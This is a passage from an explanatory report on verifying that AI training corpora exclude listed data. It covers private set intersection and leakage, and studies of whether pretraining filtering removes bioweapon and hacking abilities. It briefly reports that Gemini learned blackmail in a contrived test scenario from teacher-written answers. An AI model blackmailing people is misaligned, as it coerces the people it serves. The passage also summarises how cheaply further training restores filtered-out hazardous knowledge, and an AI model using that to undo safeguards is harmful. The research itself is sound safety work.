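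Counts tolerate noise much better. With ε = 1, a standard method changes a count by about 1 on average, which hardly matters if the count is 1,000. In Google's example, noise changes a count of 35 advertising impressions to 38, which is close enough for an advertiser. The same change would turn 0 matches into 3 and make a clean corpus fail. Boyd and colleagues rejected noise because they needed to determine exactly whether a count was above or below a threshold.

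Noise can also be added to the inputs. In *PrivacyGo* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2025), both parties add random numbers of dummy items, some of which match, so neither learns the true size of the intersection. A party could learn the true size by leaving out its own dummies, so the system uses secure hardware to attest that each party has added them. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) also hides the size with dummy matches, but only if both parties follow the protocol. In a one-bit check, a single dummy match would cause a false alarm.

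Repeated answers leak more information, even when each one is noisy. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) calculates an upper bound on an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in a model's training data, starting from 50%. At one noise setting, the bound is 54% after one answer and 91% after a hundred. At a much stricter setting, it is only 51% after a million answers. An exact yes or no has no noise to adjust, so the parties can only limit the number of runs and control the inputs.

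Some designers accept a little leakage in return for speed. In *Cheaper Private Set Intersection via Differentially Private Leakage*, Groce, Rindal and Rosulek (2019) let a protocol secure against malicious parties leak a limited amount of noisy information, which reduced the resources it needed by up to 63%.

### After a match

An answer of "something in common" doesn't tell either party which item matched, how many matches there were, or whether the match was false, as it easily can be with billions of documents. The developer doesn't know what to remove, and the auditor doesn't know how serious the problem is. To find out, someone has to learn more:

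| Next step | What the developer learns | What the auditor learns | What a third party learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the match to the developer | Which of its documents match | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Show the match to the auditor | Nothing more | Which list items the corpus contains | Nothing |
| Have a third party review the match | Whether it is real | Whether it is real | The matching documents and list items |
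| Remove documents and run the check again | One more bit per run | One more bit per run | Nothing |

Showing the match to the developer makes removal easy. Kerschbaum and colleagues describe a one-sided form of PSI in which only one party receives the intersection, so the developer can see the match without the auditor seeing anything. The developer can also see whether the match is just a common licence text, but it can't prove this to the auditor without showing the document. The developer has to know which protected records to delete. With hazardous biological data, however, the developer learns which of its documents an expert considers dangerous. SecureDNA limits this risk by showing matches only for publicly known hazards.

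If the auditor sees the match instead, the developer learns nothing about the list, but the auditor learns something about the corpus. The auditor can recognise a stock phrase that should never have been on the list, but it may not be able to judge a partial match without reading the rest of the document. It also has to tell the developer something before the developer can remove anything.

A third party could read the matching document and list entry and report only whether the match is real. This requires less trust than giving an intermediary the whole corpus and list, because the reviewer sees only the matching items. Falzon and Tang suggest an auditing firm for the related job of authorising inputs. But if the match is real, the reviewer has to tell the developer which document to remove, and that discloses part of the list.

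A developer that isn't shown the match doesn't know which documents to remove before running the check again. It could find one match among 10 billion documents by testing parts of the corpus, but this would take about 34 runs, which is probably more than any sensible limit would allow. It would then know as much as if it had been shown the match at the start. Discarding a whole suspect source takes fewer runs and reveals less about the list, but it also removes harmless data. Neither approach changes a model that has already been trained on the document.

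The parties should choose among these steps before the first run, because after a positive answer each has a reason to prefer the step that exposes the other's data. If they agree that the developer may see any match, a one-sided PSI protocol can do the check and the follow-up in one run. Giving the matches to the auditor is riskier, because an auditor who entered 100,000 newspaper articles would learn which of them the developer had copied. A one-bit check would reveal only that the developer had copied at least one.

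## What a clean answer says about the model's abilities

Suppose a check finds no overlap, both sides committed to their data in time, and a complete record ties the corpus to the model. For protected records, held-out test questions and child-abuse images, this is nearly enough to show that the goal was met, because the goal is to keep those items out of the training set.

If the list holds hazardous knowledge, the auditor wants a model that can't help someone make a weapon. A clean answer is therefore useful only if a model trained without the listed data also lacks that ability. Researchers have studied this by comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

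### Text models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and, for the others, removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. To build a blocklist, they had a larger model extract terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones.

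The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons. Random guessing gets 25% right, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers saw no loss of general knowledge.

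Researchers then trained the filtered models further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterward. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of those added safeguards.

Filtering gave no such protection when the prompt contained the information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions that a non-expert should find easy to answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. Given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A model with a search tool may therefore be able to make up for what its training left out, if the material is public.

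Anthropic's experiments found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same number of documents. For one model in each pair, they first used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless subjects. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. Neither model scored far above guessing, so the result is a poor guide to what filtering would do to a much more capable model.

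Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's accuracy doesn't reliably predict its effect on a model. The most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. When they added a classifier of this type as a second filtering step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

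### Protein models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how the effect of filtering changes with a model's size. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to guess hidden amino acids in the chains that form proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries.

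Filtering mainly affected the models' predictions about viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the models' rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest model, the rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 after filtering removed all viral proteins from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by almost the same amount without filtering (0.232) as with it (0.231). Filtering therefore held back the larger models more, because they would otherwise have learned more about viruses.

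The effect also varied greatly between virus families. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The filter had removed every known influenza protein, yet the model ranked these mutations almost as well as the unfiltered model did. Filtering can't remove an ability that the data never gave the model, and the researchers found that filtering generally did the most damage to the families that the unfiltered model had learned best, at least in guessing hidden amino acids. An auditor who knew only that the corpus had no influenza proteins would have learned almost nothing about how well the model could rank these mutations.

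Further training on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case was the model with 3 billion weights, which took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. At the same hourly rate, retraining a model with 650 million weights cost about 15 dollars. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Their estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data, but most of the relevant sequences are public. In one test, further training on data that the filter had allowed restored part of the lost performance.

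The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. Their tests also measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, not how much it would help someone cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind. Even so, the results weaken the argument that filtering justifies publishing model weights. Developers have sometimes made that argument, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

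### Why the text filter seemed to last longer

Much of the contrast between the two results comes from measuring the text models' resistance in updates (10,000) and the protein models' recovery in dollars (less than 80). Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one full run of further training in the text experiment costs about 50 dollars at current prices, and that undoing that filter would cost under 100 dollars if the data is at hand. They take the experiment to mean that 10,000 updates are enough to recover the lost knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted for up to 10,000 updates. On either reading, the experiment tested the filter only against a very small budget.

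The text and protein models also had different things to relearn. WMDP-Bio mostly asks for specific facts, which a model can rarely work out without having read them. A protein model relies on general patterns, and viral proteins probably share many of these with the proteins the filter left in, so it kept part of the ability and had less to regain. The protein models also relearned from the same kind of data as the test used, whereas the text models had to learn facts from long scientific documents and apply them to exam questions. Neither study tested these explanations.

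### From a filtered topic to a list of items

These experiments removed whole topics, so their results don't carry over directly to an exclusion check. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 8.42% would be 842 million, more than 8,000 times the number of items on a list of 100,000. If removing an entire topic lowers an ability only partly or temporarily, leaving out a small sample of that topic will usually lower it less.

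The protein study is somewhat closer to an exclusion check, because its filters removed defined sets of database entries rather than classifying texts by topic. When a filter covered only some virus families, the model with 650 million weights became worse at predicting hidden amino acids mainly in those families. It didn't make up for the missing data by learning from other viruses. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for controls on specific data, such as those in the Biosecurity Data Level framework. But their filters removed every entry in a category. If a list named only some members of a virus family, the model could still learn from the rest.

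Leaving out a few items could matter more if they are the only source of the knowledge. Further training took few resources in the protein study partly because the viral sequences are public. If a list consists of unpublished, tightly controlled laboratory measurements, someone who downloads the model can't easily add them through further training or paste them into a prompt. A clean answer would then be more valuable, but it still wouldn't show how much a model could have learned from those measurements, or whether it could reach similar conclusions from other data. Finding out would take another comparison of models trained with and without the measurements.

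A model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't visibly contain it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied the later training of Google's Gemini, which uses example answers written by another model, the teacher. They traced confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the unwanted behaviour, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not. These behaviours are habits rather than hazardous knowledge, so the finding may not apply to a list of pathogen data. But it does show that removing the examples that seem responsible for a behaviour may not stop it.

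### Moonshot's claim about hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights would be public. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding skills (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

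Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives a fuller account of the announcement. Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept growing during the later stages of training. It traced this to security material mixed into its general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. It then compared the result with a version trained without these removals, on an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds Moonshot's scores for two other models:

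| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them the new model would have solved 57 percentage points more tasks than its predecessor, and they reduced that gain by only about a sixth. The remaining gain presumably came from general improvements in coding and in carrying out long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model probably kept much of what K3 had learned about hacking.

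Maier welcomed the comparison as rare and useful, but said the effect was more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests and that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download. Moonshot argued in its defence that the model still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check their own software. Maier considered this a serious argument but pointed out that it rests on an internal test outsiders can't check.

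Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so outsiders can now measure its abilities. It performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest range.

Outsiders still can't check the filtering itself without the training data, or at least the unfiltered version of the model for comparison, and Moonshot promised only the weights of the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

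A private exclusion check could supply part of the missing evidence. An auditor with a confidential list of, say, working attack programs could learn whether any remained in the corpus or the reinforcement-learning tasks, without Moonshot having to show its data to anyone. With a full record of training, including that of Kimi K3, the answer would apply to the model itself. Because the weights are public, anyone could confirm that the record describes the model people are using.

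The check could not confirm that Moonshot removed "cyber-related data", because that topic has no clear boundary and a list of attack programs is only a sample of it. It also would not verify the two test scores or cover data that users add after downloading the model. AISI's test is much better evidence about the model's abilities. Moonshot could have passed an exclusion check with a correct clean answer, and the model would still have matched Claude Mythos 5 on those three ranges.
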